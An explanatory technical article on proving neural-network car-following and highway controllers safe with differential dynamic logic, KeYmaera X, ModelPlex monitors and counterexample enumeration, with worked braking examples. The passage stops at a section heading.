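# Verifying neural-network driving controllers against polynomial safety conditions, and what enumerating counterexamples adds

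## What is being checked, and why testing and linear checks fall short

A neural-network controller is a trained network that reads measurements such as positions and speeds and outputs an acceleration or a driving action. The standard example is adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another along a single lane. The network reads the gap to the car ahead and the speeds several times a second, then makes the car brake, coast or accelerate. Engineers use training because it can balance aims that are awkward to write as rules, such as comfort, energy use and not falling too far behind. But the car must also never hit the one ahead, in any traffic situation and on a trip of any length, so good average performance is not enough.

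*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops a way to prove such a requirement for a given network. Its running example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a simulated highway where the car ahead may brake or speed up. The network in the first paper outputs an acceleration value. The highway network has three outputs, for braking, idling and accelerating, and the surrounding software carries out the action with the largest output.

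### A function made of flat pieces

Both studies use ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive and zero otherwise; in symbols, it computes max(0, x). Two units are enough to show what follows from this. Let d be the gap in metres and c the closing speed in metres per second, and let the network compute an acceleration a in m/s²:

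h₁ = max(0, d − 4c)

h₂ = max(0, c − 5)

a = 0.05·h₁ − 0.4·h₂

The first unit is active when the gap is longer than four seconds of closing, and it raises the acceleration. The second is active when the car closes in faster than 5 m/s, and it lowers the acceleration. With a gap of 40 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, h₁ is 16, h₂ is 1, and the car accelerates gently at 0.4 m/s². With 20 m and 10 m/s, h₁ is zero, h₂ is 5, and the car brakes at 2 m/s². Depending on which units are active, the whole network reduces to one of four simple formulas:

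| Inputs | Active units | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| d ≤ 4c and c ≤ 5 | neither | 0 |
| d > 4c and c ≤ 5 | first | 0.05d − 0.2c |
| d ≤ 4c and c > 5 | second | 2 − 0.4c |
| d > 4c and c > 5 | both | 0.05d − 0.6c + 2 |

Every formula in the last column is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, with no products or powers. The regions in the first column have straight edges, so once the inputs have upper and lower limits, each region is a polytope (a polygon in two dimensions).

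Larger networks have the same structure with many more pieces. A first layer of 64 units divides the plane of gaps and speeds along at most 64 straight lines, giving at most 2,081 pieces. Each later layer receives inputs that are affine on each piece, so it cuts the pieces again along straight lines. The number of conceivable on/off patterns doubles with every unit, which is the main reason exact analysis takes so much computation, although with only two inputs most patterns never occur. On any single piece, checking whether the output can cross a given threshold is a linear problem that computers solve quickly, and this is much of the reason network verifiers succeed.

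### Braking distance brings in a square

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. At 5 m/s², that is 40 m from 20 m/s and 90 m from 30 m/s, so a 50% increase in speed more than doubles the distance. If both cars may brake, the safety condition contains the squares of both speeds. The car also holds the acceleration the network chooses until the next decision. This changes the speed from which it may then have to stop, so the network's output also appears inside a square. The safety condition is therefore polynomial, and the boundary between safe and unsafe states is a curve.

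Replacing the stopping-distance curve with a straight line misclassifies some cases. Take a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 5 m/s², and speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. A line through the curve's two end points requires a gap of 5v − 60 metres. At 25 m/s this is 65 m, but the car needs only 62.5 m, so the rule rejects a car with a 64 m gap that could stop in time. The tangent to the curve at 25 m/s requires too small a gap at other speeds. Its formula is 5v − 62.5 metres, which gives 37.5 m at 20 m/s, so the rule accepts a car at that speed with a 38 m gap, although the car needs 40 m and will hit the obstacle. Using several shorter line segments reduces both errors but doesn't remove them, and each extra segment adds cases to check.

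Teuber and colleagues found that off-the-shelf verifiers accepted only linear queries in a fixed logical form, with one list of constraints on the inputs and another list of alternative constraints that may involve the outputs. A braking condition meets neither restriction because it contains squares and nests several cases inside one another. The cases are needed because what the car may do depends on how fast it is going and on whether it would stop before its next decision.

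Their description dates from 2024, and the language for such queries has since changed. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a version of the field's common query language whose grammar includes multiplication, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe it as handling nonlinear operations. It is still harder to answer a polynomial query than to write one. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition handled most benchmarks in the new format but reverted to the old one when they encountered constructs they did not recognise.

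Other, general solvers accept polynomials directly. Many are SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over, for example, real arithmetic can be satisfied. These general solvers have difficulty with the neural network. Teuber and colleagues gave six general solvers a car-following condition and a network with four layers of 64 units, and none reached a verdict.

### What a test run can and cannot show

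Simulation is the obvious first check. The tester chooses a starting state, lets the network drive and watches for a collision. A crash shows that the controller is unsafe, at least for the simulated car, but a lack of crashes is much weaker evidence that it is safe. If 1,000 independent runs produce no crashes, the crash rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and this bound applies only to starting states and traffic drawn in the same way as in the test.

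Prebet and colleagues simulated their second highway network 1,000 times behind a car that braked hard, and it never crashed. They then verified the same network and found 11,059 regions of inputs containing violations of the safety condition. Simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes. They suspect that the simulator's default setting draws its starting states from a small part of the admissible ones.

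In the other case, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 time steps without crashing. They then verified it, expecting it to be safe or nearly safe, but found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. Training and testing had both used uniformly random gusts, which hardly ever produce the sequences that expose the fault, so more test runs of the same kind would have helped very little.

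### Open loop and closed loop

Open-loop verification examines the network by itself. The verifier takes a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs and determines whether the condition holds for every input in the set, including the infinitely many that no test would try. It does not account for the motion of the cars. Suppose a verifier proves that a network brakes fully whenever the gap is below 20 m. A car that approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s will still hit it, because the car needs 90 m to stop. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, states that tools of this kind cannot establish that a control system stays safe over time.

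Closed-loop verification checks the network together with the car's equations of motion. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines such a system as safe over a fixed number of time steps if no trajectory from a permitted initial state enters the unsafe set at any of those steps. A verification tool computes the set of states the car can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. At ten decisions a second, checking ten seconds of driving means chaining together a hundred copies of the network and a hundred copies of the equations of motion. To keep this manageable, tools enclose the true set of reachable states in a simpler, larger one, and the excess can grow from step to step. Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle.

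Teuber and colleagues object that even a successful closed-loop check typically guarantees safety for seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. A fixed time horizon may be enough for a manoeuvre with a natural end, such as parking, but car following has no natural end.

### Sound, complete, counterexample

A query to an open-loop verifier describes a failure. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no input produces that failure. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input for which the network's output breaks the safety condition. In car following, a counterexample is a state in which full braking would still prevent a collision, but after the network's action it might no longer be enough. A counterexample may not lead to a crash, because the car ahead may not brake.

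A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe, and complete if it never reports a violation that does not exist. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that prints "unsafe" for every network is sound and one that always prints "safe" is complete. Of the two straight lines drawn earlier, a check against the line through the end points is sound but incomplete, because it rejects cars that could stop, while a check against the tangent is complete but unsound.

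Modern verifiers have a similar problem inside the network, where they compute linear bounds on the output that are sound but may be too loose to settle the question. Akinwande and colleagues describe the usual remedy, branch and bound. The verifier splits the set of inputs, or fixes a unit as active or inactive, and computes new bounds for each part until it proves every part or finds a real counterexample in one of them. This restores completeness, but only for the condition the verifier was given. If that condition is a linear approximation of a curved one, some violations may be spurious, because they don't violate the exact condition. Teuber and colleagues found such violations in a network for aircraft collision avoidance, and could prove the network safe in the scenario they examined only by testing each apparent violation against the exact polynomial.

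Soundness also depends on which arithmetic is used. Many solvers, as Roy and colleagues point out, treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. This mismatch caused problems for the competition organisers. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints only up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be right. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues therefore required the input of every counterexample to meet the original constraints exactly.

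### Settling the physics first

Car following needs a check that covers every input, as open-loop verification does, and also covers the cars' motion over unlimited time. Teuber and colleagues obtain one by proving the part about motion separately, before considering the network.

They use differential dynamic logic (dL) for this, a logic for proving properties of programs that mix discrete control decisions with differential equations. A dL model of car following is a loop that can repeat any number of times. In each pass, a controller chooses an acceleration, and the cars then move according to their equations of motion for at most a fixed reaction time. The model replaces the network with a control envelope, which specifies all the actions allowed in each state. The envelope always allows full braking, but it allows coasting or accelerating only where the car will still have room to brake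 at its next decision.

The proof uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while the controller stays within the envelope. Here the set contains the states from which full braking still prevents a collision. If the system starts in this set and the controller takes any allowed action, the cars do not collide before the next decision, and the new state is also in the set. Since each round of the loop ends in a state from which another can begin, proving this for one round proves it for a trip of any length.

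Prebet and colleagues use the example of a deliberately unrealistic car that can set its velocity directly and must stay at a positive position. The safety envelope allows any velocity that would not bring the car to position zero before the next decision. With 10 m left and at most half a second between decisions, that means any velocity above −20 m/s. This condition is linear, and most current verifiers could check a network against it. The squared term appears once the car has to accelerate and brake, as real cars do.

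It remains to replace the envelope with the network. If the network selects an allowed action in every state of the invariant, the safety proof carries over to it, within the physical model. That is a question about single decisions by the network alone, so an open-loop verifier can in principle answer it, provided it can handle the polynomials. The work then runs in this order:

1. Model the cars in dL, write down the envelope and prove it safe, with the help of a theorem prover called KeYmaera X.
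2. Derive a controller monitor, a formula over the current state and the chosen action that holds only if the envelope allows the action. The query is then whether some state in the invariant leads the network to an output that violates the monitor. Teuber and colleagues call this route from proof to query VerSAILLE.
3. Put the query to the network with NCubeV, their tool for polynomial queries about ReLU networks.
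4. If the network fails, list every counterexample region, that is, every polytope of inputs on which the network is a single affine function and which contains at least one violation.
5. Start simulations from those regions to find out which violations end in a crash.
6. Retrain the network on the states where it failed and put the query to it again, or guard it with a shield, a runtime check that replaces or excludes actions the monitor rejects.

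## Writing the safety condition for a car-following network

The adaptive cruise control model of Teuber and colleagues describes a car following another in the same lane, where the car ahead keeps a constant speed. The gap p is the distance between the cars. The relative speed v is the rate at which p changes, so v is negative while the follower closes in. At each decision, the controller sets a relative acceleration a, the rate at which v changes, and holds it until the next decision, at most T seconds later. The cars have collided if p reaches zero.

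Positive values of a open the gap, so they represent braking, and negative values represent speeding up. (The output of the two-unit example network had the opposite sign.) The strongest braking is B and the strongest acceleration is A, so a lies between −A and B. Teuber and colleagues use the sign of a inconsistently. In their main formula, v changes at the rate −a, which makes sense if a is the follower's own acceleration, but the constraints in their appendix are correct only if v changes at the rate a. Their experiments give A and B the same value, so the range of a is the same either way.

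### The model as one formula

With the signs made uniform, the claim that the control envelope is safe is a single formula of dL:

init → [ ( ctrl ; c := 0 ; { p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T } )∗ ] p > 0

It means that if the cars start in a state satisfying the condition init, the gap is positive after every possible run of the program in square brackets.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| init → | The claim concerns only starting states that satisfy init |
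| [ … ] p > 0 | After every run of the program in the brackets, p is positive |
| ctrl | The envelope sets a to one of the values it allows |
| c := 0 | A stopwatch c returns to zero |
| p′ = v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 | The gap changes at rate v, the relative speed at rate a, and the stopwatch runs |
| & c ≤ T | The motion ends by the time the stopwatch reaches T |
| ( … )∗ | The round repeats any number of times, including none |

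The motion can end at any moment up to T, so the controller doesn't have to run at regular intervals, and a run of the program can end at any point between two decisions. Since p must be positive after every run, the formula rules out a collision at every instant, including those between decisions.

### Deriving the invariant

Suppose the follower is closing in and brakes as hard as it can. The closing stops after −v/B seconds, and by then the gap has shrunk by v²/(2B). This is the ordinary stopping distance with relative speed in place of speed. Full braking therefore avoids a collision if p is greater than v²/(2B), or equivalently if 2Bp is greater than v². Teuber and colleagues use almost exactly this as their invariant:

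p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v²

The same formula serves as init, so the guarantee applies to every trip that starts inside the invariant.

Let m = 2Bp − v² be the margin in this condition. The gap changes at rate v and the relative speed at rate a, so m changes at the rate 2Bv − 2va, which is 2v(B − a). Under full braking this rate is zero, so the margin stays constant. Under any weaker braking, the margin shrinks while the car closes in and grows while the gap opens. A controller that brakes late therefore loses margin that it can't recover until the gap starts to open.

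The condition as printed is slightly too permissive. If 2Bp exactly equals v² and the car is closing in, full braking brings the gap to zero at the moment the speeds match, which is a collision under the requirement p > 0. A strict inequality fixes this and removes only the states on the boundary curve. A network that passes the check on the larger set also passes on the smaller one, so the fix doesn't affect the check of the network.

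The condition also doesn't depend on the sign of v, so it can fail when the cars are moving apart. With B = 100, a 5 m gap widening at 40 m/s fails because v² is 1,600 and 2Bp is 1,000. The proof therefore doesn't cover a trip that starts in this harmless state.

### The envelope's three options

The envelope offers the controller a choice among three kinds of action:

ctrl = a := B ∪ ( a := 0 ; ?hold ) ∪ ( a := ∗ ; ?choose )

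The symbol ∪ means that the program may take any of the branches. The assignment a := ∗ gives a an arbitrary value, and a question mark introduces a test that ends the run if its condition fails. The car may always brake fully. It may hold its relative speed, with a = 0, under this condition:

hold: 2B(p + Tv) > v²

After T seconds at constant relative speed, the gap is p + Tv. The condition is the invariant, with a strict inequality, applied to that later state. For any other value of a between −A and B, the speed changes as well, and there is a second requirement:

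choose: 2B(p + Tv + ½T²a) > (v + Ta)², and at least one of v + Ta < 0, v > 0 and v² < 2ap

The first inequality again requires the invariant to hold T seconds later. The second requirement covers the time in between. If the car is still closing in after T seconds, the margin has been shrinking the whole time, so checking the final value is enough. If the gap is already opening at the start, its smallest value is at the start or the end. But if the car starts out closing in and brakes hard enough to reverse this within T seconds, it is closest to the car ahead partway through. The last alternative, v² < 2ap, ensures that the gap is still positive at that point.

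This matters when the gap is small. Suppose B = 100 and T = 0.1, the gap is 13.5 cm, the closing speed is 5 m/s, and the controller brakes at 90 m/s². After 0.1 s the gap is 8.5 cm and growing, and the first inequality holds. But the computed gap fell to about −4 mm before then, which means the cars touched, so the second requirement excludes this action.

The unconditional first branch also keeps the safety formula from being vacuously true, because it makes full braking available in every state. Square brackets refer only to runs that finish, and a failed test ends a run early. If a state allowed no action, no run would get past the controller, so the formula would automatically be true there.

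An envelope that allowed only full braking would be just as safe, but no useful cruise control could comply with it. Prebet and colleagues therefore recommend envelopes that include the widest range of behaviour that can be proved safe. Engineers can write such an envelope by hand and prove it in KeYmaera X. According to Teuber and colleagues, engineers can also take a proved envelope from the control literature or generate one with the synthesis tool CESAR.

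### Five metres at 25 metres per second

Teuber and colleagues set B = A = 100 and T = 0.1 when they checked their networks. Consider a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, so p = 5 and v = −25. One of the networks they trained makes an unsafe decision close to this state. Full braking needs 25²/200 = 3.125 m, so the state is inside the invariant with almost 2 m to spare. The controller has a tenth of a second before its next decision, and the outcome depends on a:

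| Relative braking a (m/s²) | Gap after 0.1 s (m) | Closing speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Gap then needed for full braking (m) | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 25 | 3.125 | forbids |
| 20 | 2.60 | 23 | 2.645 | forbids |
| 30 | 2.65 | 22 | 2.420 | allows |
| 100 | 3.00 | 15 | 1.125 | allows |

The dividing line comes from the first inequality of the third option. With these numbers, that inequality becomes 500 + a > (25 − 0.1a)², which holds within the permitted range when a is above about 21.6.

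If the follower holds its speed in this state for the full tenth of a second, it will hit the car ahead at about 11 m/s even if it then brakes fully. If the next decision comes within 0.075 seconds, the follower can still avoid the collision. The envelope must forbid holding speed anyway, because T is the longest delay the model permits and the controller can't count on a shorter one.

An allowed action can still be a poor one. After braking at 30 m/s², the car is inside the invariant, but it has only 23 cm more than full braking needs, and at the next decision it must brake at more than about 87 m/s². The envelope allows both this and braking smoothly from the start, so comfort depends on the training.

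None of these figures describes a real car. A braking rate of 100 m/s² is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, while a road car on dry asphalt can brake at roughly 10 m/s² at most. At 10 m/s², reducing a closing speed of 25 m/s to zero takes about 31 m, so a car in the state above can't avoid a crash. The envelope and the invariant contain B and T as symbols, so an engineer can insert realistic values without changing the formulas. But the verdict on a particular network holds only for the values used in the check, and a network trained for such strong brakes would probably have to be retrained.

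### From envelope to monitor

The envelope is a program that generates actions, but checking a network requires a formula that evaluates an action the network has chosen. ModelPlex derives this formula from the envelope. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed it for systems in operation, where a small piece of software checks each command against the proved model and substitutes a safe action if the command doesn't match the model.

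They use a water tank to explain why simpler checks come too late. Software that checks only for overflow raises the alarm after the tank has overflowed. Checking the invariant also comes too late, because the fallback action may no longer help once the state has left it. The car's software therefore has to check the chosen acceleration before the car carries it out.

ModelPlex writes a for the old value of a variable and a⁺ for the new one. The starting point is a dL formula with angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run" where square brackets mean "after every run":

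⟨ctrl⟩ a = a⁺

This holds if the envelope has at least one run that ends with the acceleration a⁺, in other words, if it allows a⁺ in the current state. The theorem prover then removes the program piece by piece. A choice between branches becomes an "or". The assignment a := B becomes the equation a⁺ = B. An arbitrary assignment followed by a test becomes the test itself, with a⁺ in place of a. What remains is the controller monitor, which holds if at least one of these is true:

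- a⁺ = B
- a⁺ = 0 and 2B(p + Tv) > v²
- −A ≤ a⁺ ≤ B, and the "choose" condition holds with a⁺ in place of a

The full monitor also requires p and v to stay the same during the decision, because the controller's computation doesn't move the car. The monitor contains no program, differential equation or "for all", so evaluating it takes only a few multiplications and comparisons.

Under the definition that Teuber and colleagues adopt, a monitor is correct if it implies the formula with angle brackets. A correct monitor may reject some actions that the envelope allows, which makes it harder for a network to pass, but it must never accept one that the envelope forbids. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies dL to a safety model for self-driving cars, explains the benefit using two measured states. If the monitor confirms that the model can get from the first to the second, the safety proof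 also applies to the second.

ModelPlex can also produce other monitors, including one that checks whether the measured motion fits the differential equations. VerSAILLE uses only the controller monitor, so it still assumes that the cars move as the equations describe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) emphasises that a proof about a model applies to a physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

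### From monitor to query

A runtime monitor judges one decision at a time, as the car makes it. VerSAILLE takes the same formula and applies it to every decision the network could make, before the car is on the road. Write g(p, v) for the network's output. The query is then:

Is there a state with p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v² for which a⁺ = g(p, v) violates the monitor?

In short, it is "invariant and not monitor". If it is unsatisfiable, the network complies with the monitor in every state of the invariant.

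In the two-unit example network, only the second unit is active at a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 25 m/s, and the network brakes at 8 m/s², which would be hard braking in an ordinary car. In this model, this state requires braking at more than 21.6 m/s², so the monitor rejects the action and the state is a counterexample.

The query must be restricted to states inside the invariant. If a car is already outside it and closing on the car ahead, the monitor accepts only full braking, and even that is too late to prevent a collision. A query over all states would therefore require full braking in states a compliant network never reaches, and would reject networks that are safe in every state they can reach.

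The query still contains the monitor's three cases, joined by "or", and the squared terms inside them. On each piece of a ReLU network, a⁺ is an affine function of p and v, so the query there reduces to quadratic inequalities in those two unknowns.

### Why one check covers a trip of any length

The soundness theorem of Teuber and colleagues connects the answer to this query with the original safety claim. The theorem assumes a valid dL formula for the envelope, a correct controller monitor and an invariant. If a sound verifier reports that "invariant and not monitor" is unsatisfiable for a network, the same safety formula is valid with the network in place of the envelope. The verifier doesn't have to be complete, because an incomplete verifier can at worst fail to approve a safe network.

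The proof is by induction on the number of rounds:

1. At the start, init holds. In this model it is the same formula as the invariant, so the state is in the invariant and the gap is positive.
2. Suppose the state is in the invariant after some number of rounds. The network reads p and v and outputs a⁺. The verifier found no violation in the invariant, so this output satisfies the monitor.
3. Because the monitor is correct, the envelope has a run that chooses the same a⁺ in the same state.
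4. The cars then move according to the same equations, whichever controller made the choice. Any state they reach is therefore one that the envelope could also have led to.
5. The proof about the envelope applies to that state. The gap is positive, the invariant holds, and the argument can start again from step 2.

The number of rounds already driven plays no part in steps 2 to 5, so the length of the trip doesn't matter.

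The fifth step relies on the earlier proof about the envelope. Mitsch and Platzer list the three facts such a proof needs: the initial condition implies the invariant, one round of the loop preserves it, and the invariant implies safety. For the two cars, the first fact is trivial because the initial condition and the invariant are the same formula, and the third is trivial because p > 0 is part of the invariant. Only the second is difficult, because the theorem prover has to reason about the differential equations. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so Teuber and colleagues do it once and reuse the resulting formulas whenever they retrain or replace a network.

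### Putting the network inside the logic

There is a gap in the argument as told so far. The theorem concerns a formula in which the network takes the place of the envelope, but such a formula can contain only programs written in the language of dL, and a trained network is a collection of weight matrices. Teuber and colleagues close it with what they call a nondeterministic mirror, a dL program that behaves exactly like the network:

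a⁺ := ∗ ; ?( a⁺ = g(p, v) ) ; a := a⁺

The program picks an arbitrary number, continues only if it equals the network's output, and then uses it as the acceleration. Exactly one number passes this test in each state. The test must be a formula of arithmetic, which is easy to write for a ReLU network. A unit with input z and output h satisfies "z > 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". Together, the formulas for all the units and weighted sums describe the whole network. This description must have a solution for every input, just as the envelope must always allow some action. Otherwise, the mirror could count as "safe" because it never completes a run.

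The mirror is a theoretical device that lets a single proof combine the prover's result about the cars with the verifier's result about the network. An engineer never has to write it out or load it into KeYmaera X, which would handle thousands of weights poorly.

It also shows that a mirror exists for many kinds of network besides ReLU networks, including those built from smooth functions such as the sigmoid, whose derivative is a polynomial in the sigmoid itself. If every unit is piecewise polynomial, the query is decidable, meaning some algorithm always answers it in finite time. This decidability result is theoretical, and NCubeV handles only ReLU networks.

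### Limiting the range of values

The invariant has no upper limit on the gap, so it includes a follower a thousand kilometres behind. Nobody trains a cruise control for that situation, and its output there may be arbitrary. VerSAILLE can therefore restrict the query to the values for which the network was designed. In the car-following example, gaps range from 0 to 100, relative speeds from −200 to 200 and accelerations from −100 to 100. The limit on relative speed has no effect, because the invariant already excludes relative speeds above about 141 m/s for gaps up to 100 m.

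To justify the restriction, Teuber and colleagues end each round of the model with a test that discards any run in which a value has left its range. Removing runs can't make a safe model unsafe, so the existing proof about the envelope still holds and the ranges become part of the invariant.

As a result, the guarantee no longer covers the runs that the test removes. If the follower drops more than 100 m behind, the guarantee stops applying, even though the follower is in no danger at that moment. A new guarantee begins if the follower later comes back within 100 m in a state that satisfies the invariant, but the proof does not establish that it will return in such a state. The guarantee for "a trip of any length" therefore covers only trips during which the gap stays within 100 m, unless a separate argument covers the rest.

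The query also restricts the network's outputs to accelerations between −100 and 100, so it doesn't check a state in which the network outputs −150. If the car's software clips that output to −100, the car accelerates as hard as it can in an unchecked state. An engineer can avoid this by treating the clipping as part of the network, since clipping is a piecewise affine operation that two ReLU units can perform.

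## Extending the condition to highway driving

The adaptive cruise control model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. Real drivers brake, sometimes hard, and a follower that relies on this assumption will then be too close. Prebet and colleagues drop the assumption in their highway model, which they wrote for a shared exercise called the ABZ 2025 case study.

ABZ is a conference on formal methods such as Abstract State Machines, Alloy, B and Z. *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025) contains the description of the ABZ exercise and five papers that respond to it. In the exercise, a trained agent drives one car on a simulated highway, with one lane or several, and must not collide with anything. The exercise comes with a written specification, a simulator called highway-env and several ready-made agents. Each road layout has two agents, one penalized for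 crashing during training and an adversarial one rewarded for crashing (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*).

### Two cars on one lane

The dL model covers a single straight lane with two cars, the controlled "ego car" and one other car, which may be ahead or behind. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment to any value within its limits, including full braking for no reason. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The model treats each car as a point, and the cars collide when these points are less than one car length L apart.

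Bmax is the strongest braking either car can achieve, and Bmin is the braking the ego car can always achieve. The ego car's actual braking may vary between the two during a trip, for instance on a road that is wet in places. Amax and Amin are the corresponding limits for acceleration. All four are positive in the formulas below, as on Prebet and colleagues' conference slides, but their paper makes the braking rates negative.

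The model is again a loop:

( other ; ( ego ∪ ?t < tₑ + T ) ; correct ; move )∗

- "other" gives the other car any acceleration between −Bmax and Amax.
- "ego" runs the ego car's controller and stores the current time t as tₑ. The alternative after ∪ skips the controller, which is possible only if it last ran less than T seconds ago.
- "correct" sets a car's acceleration to zero if it is braking at a standstill or accelerating at top speed. Without this step, a car that kept braking would start to roll backwards.
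- "move" applies the equations of motion. It ends at the latest when the ego car's next decision is due, or when either car stops or reaches V.

Because the loop can skip the ego car's controller, the other car may change its acceleration many times between two of the ego car's decisions. As in the cruise control model, the ego car's decisions need not come at regular intervals.

### Comparing stopping positions

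Suppose the ego car is behind. Write xₑ and vₑ for its position and speed, and xₒ and vₒ for those of the other car. In the worst case, the other car brakes at Bmax and stops at xₒ + vₒ²/(2Bmax). If the ego car brakes at Bmin, it stops at xₑ + vₑ²/(2Bmin). Braking is enough if the two stopping positions are more than a car length apart:

xₑ + vₑ²/(2Bmin) + L < xₒ + vₒ²/(2Bmax)

This inequality stays true as long as the ego car brakes at Bmin or harder. The other car's stopping position moves at the rate vₒ(1 + aₒ/Bmax), where aₒ is its acceleration. Since aₒ is never below −Bmax, this rate is never negative, so the stopping position never moves backward. The same calculation for the ego car gives a rate of vₑ(1 + aₑ/Bmin), which is zero or negative while it brakes this hard.

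The inequality also rules out a collision before both cars have stopped. To hit the other car, the ego car would have to be faster at the moment of contact. Its guaranteed braking is no stronger than the other car's maximum braking, so it would need a longer distance to stop from that point, and the inequality would already have failed.

If the ego car does something other than brake hard, its stopping position may move forward before its next decision. Prebet and colleagues therefore distinguish three cases according to the chosen acceleration a:

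- **Braking at Bmin or harder.** The inequality above applies unchanged. It uses Bmin even if the car is braking harder at the moment, because the car may not be able to keep that up.
- **Braking more gently, but stopping within T seconds.** The car comes to rest after vₑ²/(2|a|) metres and stays there until its next decision, so this distance replaces vₑ²/(2Bmin).
- **Anything else.** The car may still be moving after T seconds and must then be able to brake in time. The left side of the inequality grows by a correction distance.

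The correction distance is

(1 + a/Bmin) · (vₑT + ½aT²)

The second bracket is the distance the car covers before its next decision. By then its speed has changed by aT, which changes the later stopping distance by a/Bmin times that distance. Adding this change to the distance covered gives the formula.

A stop before the next decision needs its own rule. For example, with T = 1 s, a car travelling at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² stops after 25 cm. The correction formula assumes constant acceleration for the whole second, so the car would roll forward and then back to where it started. The correction is therefore zero, and with Bmin at 5 m/s² the total distance is only 10 cm.

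### Thirty metres per second behind twenty

Take illustrative values of 5 m/s² for all braking and acceleration limits, one second for T and 5 m for the car length. The ego car drives at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. If the car ahead brakes fully, it stops after 20²/10 = 40 m. The required difference between the two positions is the ego car's total distance, plus 5 m, minus 40 m:

| Ego car's action for the next second | Distance in that second (m) | Braking distance afterwards (m) | Position difference must exceed (m) |
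|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | (included in the next column) | 90 | 55 |
| Coast | 30 | 90 | 85 |
| Accelerate | 32.5 | 122.5 | 120 |

At a difference of 80 m, the ego car must brake immediately. If it coasts for a second while the car ahead brakes fully, it will need 120 m to stop but have only 115 m, and it will hit the stationary car at about 7 m/s. If it brakes immediately, it will stop with 25 m to spare.

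Because the car ahead is unpredictable, the gap between the bumpers here must be more than 50 m to guarantee that immediate braking prevents a collision. If the car ahead kept a constant speed, the invariant would require a gap of only 10 m with the same brakes, since the closing speed is 10 m/s. If the ego car can count on braking at only 3 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 5 m/s², the required position difference for braking rises from 55 m to 115 m.

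The condition is stricter than necessary near the top speed, V. If V were 30 m/s, an ego car already at that speed could not go faster, so the "correct" step would change its acceleration to coasting. The condition would still require 120 m for that action, although 85 m would be enough. This strictness can make a network's harmless choice count as a violation, but it can't make a dangerous choice pass.

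### When the other car is behind

If the ego car is ahead, the danger comes from a car behind that speeds up. Prebet and colleagues avoid a second derivation by changing the frame of reference. To an observer travelling at the top speed V, both cars move backwards, each at V minus its own speed. A car that accelerates moves backwards more slowly, and stops when it reaches V. Accelerating therefore has the same effect in this frame as braking does on the road, and the ego car now follows the other car.

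The distance a car loses to the observer before reaching V takes the place of the stopping distance. Acceleration is enough to keep the ego car safe if

xₑ − (V − vₑ)²/(2Amin) > xₒ − (V − vₒ)²/(2Amax) + L

The two cars are swapped in the slides' version of this inequality, so the paper's version is the one to use. It has the same three cases as before, with braking and accelerating exchanged.

Suppose the top speed is 40 m/s, the other values are as above, and the ego car drives at 20 m/s with the other car behind it at 30 m/s. The ego car covers 120 m in the four seconds it needs to reach 40 m/s, while the other car covers 150 m. The positions must therefore differ by more than 35 m for acceleration to suffice. The difference must exceed 55 m if the ego car coasts for a second before accelerating, and 80 m if it brakes for that second.

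Each condition concerns one other car. An ego car with one car close in front and another close behind may have to brake to avoid the first and accelerate to avoid the second. Neither theorem guarantees safety from both cars then, and it isn't obvious that any controller could if the car behind accelerates without regard for safety.

### What KeYmaera X proved

Prebet and colleagues proved two safety formulas, one for when the ego car is behind the other car and one for when it is ahead. If the cars start at least a car length apart, and the ego car's fallback action (braking when behind, accelerating when ahead) would keep them apart, they stay at least a car length apart after every run of the loop. These starting conditions exclude only states in which a crash may already be unavoidable. The formulas also assume that the ego car's controller runs at the very start.

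The proof needs an invariant that holds both at decisions and between them. Prebet and colleagues obtain it by replacing T in the three cases with the time left until the next decision, T + tₑ − t. For a car coasting at 30 m/s, the correction distance is 30 m just after a decision and 15 m half a second later, when the car has already travelled the other 15 m.

Two further results prepare the model for a neural network, and the table includes them:

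| Result | KeYmaera X running time |
|---|---|
| The motion preserves the distance condition | 21 s (behind), 14 s (ahead) |
| The cars never collide, however long the trip | 15 s (behind), 16 s (ahead) |
| A controller with three outputs stays within the envelope | 4 s (controller), 3 s (whole model) |
| The cars never collide under that controller | 1 s (behind) |
| The simplified query is equivalent to the original one | 105 s |

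The total is about three minutes, excluding the human work of finding the invariants and writing the proof scripts, the longest of which is for the simplified query. But the constants are again symbols, so different brakes or reaction times don't require a new proof.

### From an acceleration to three outputs

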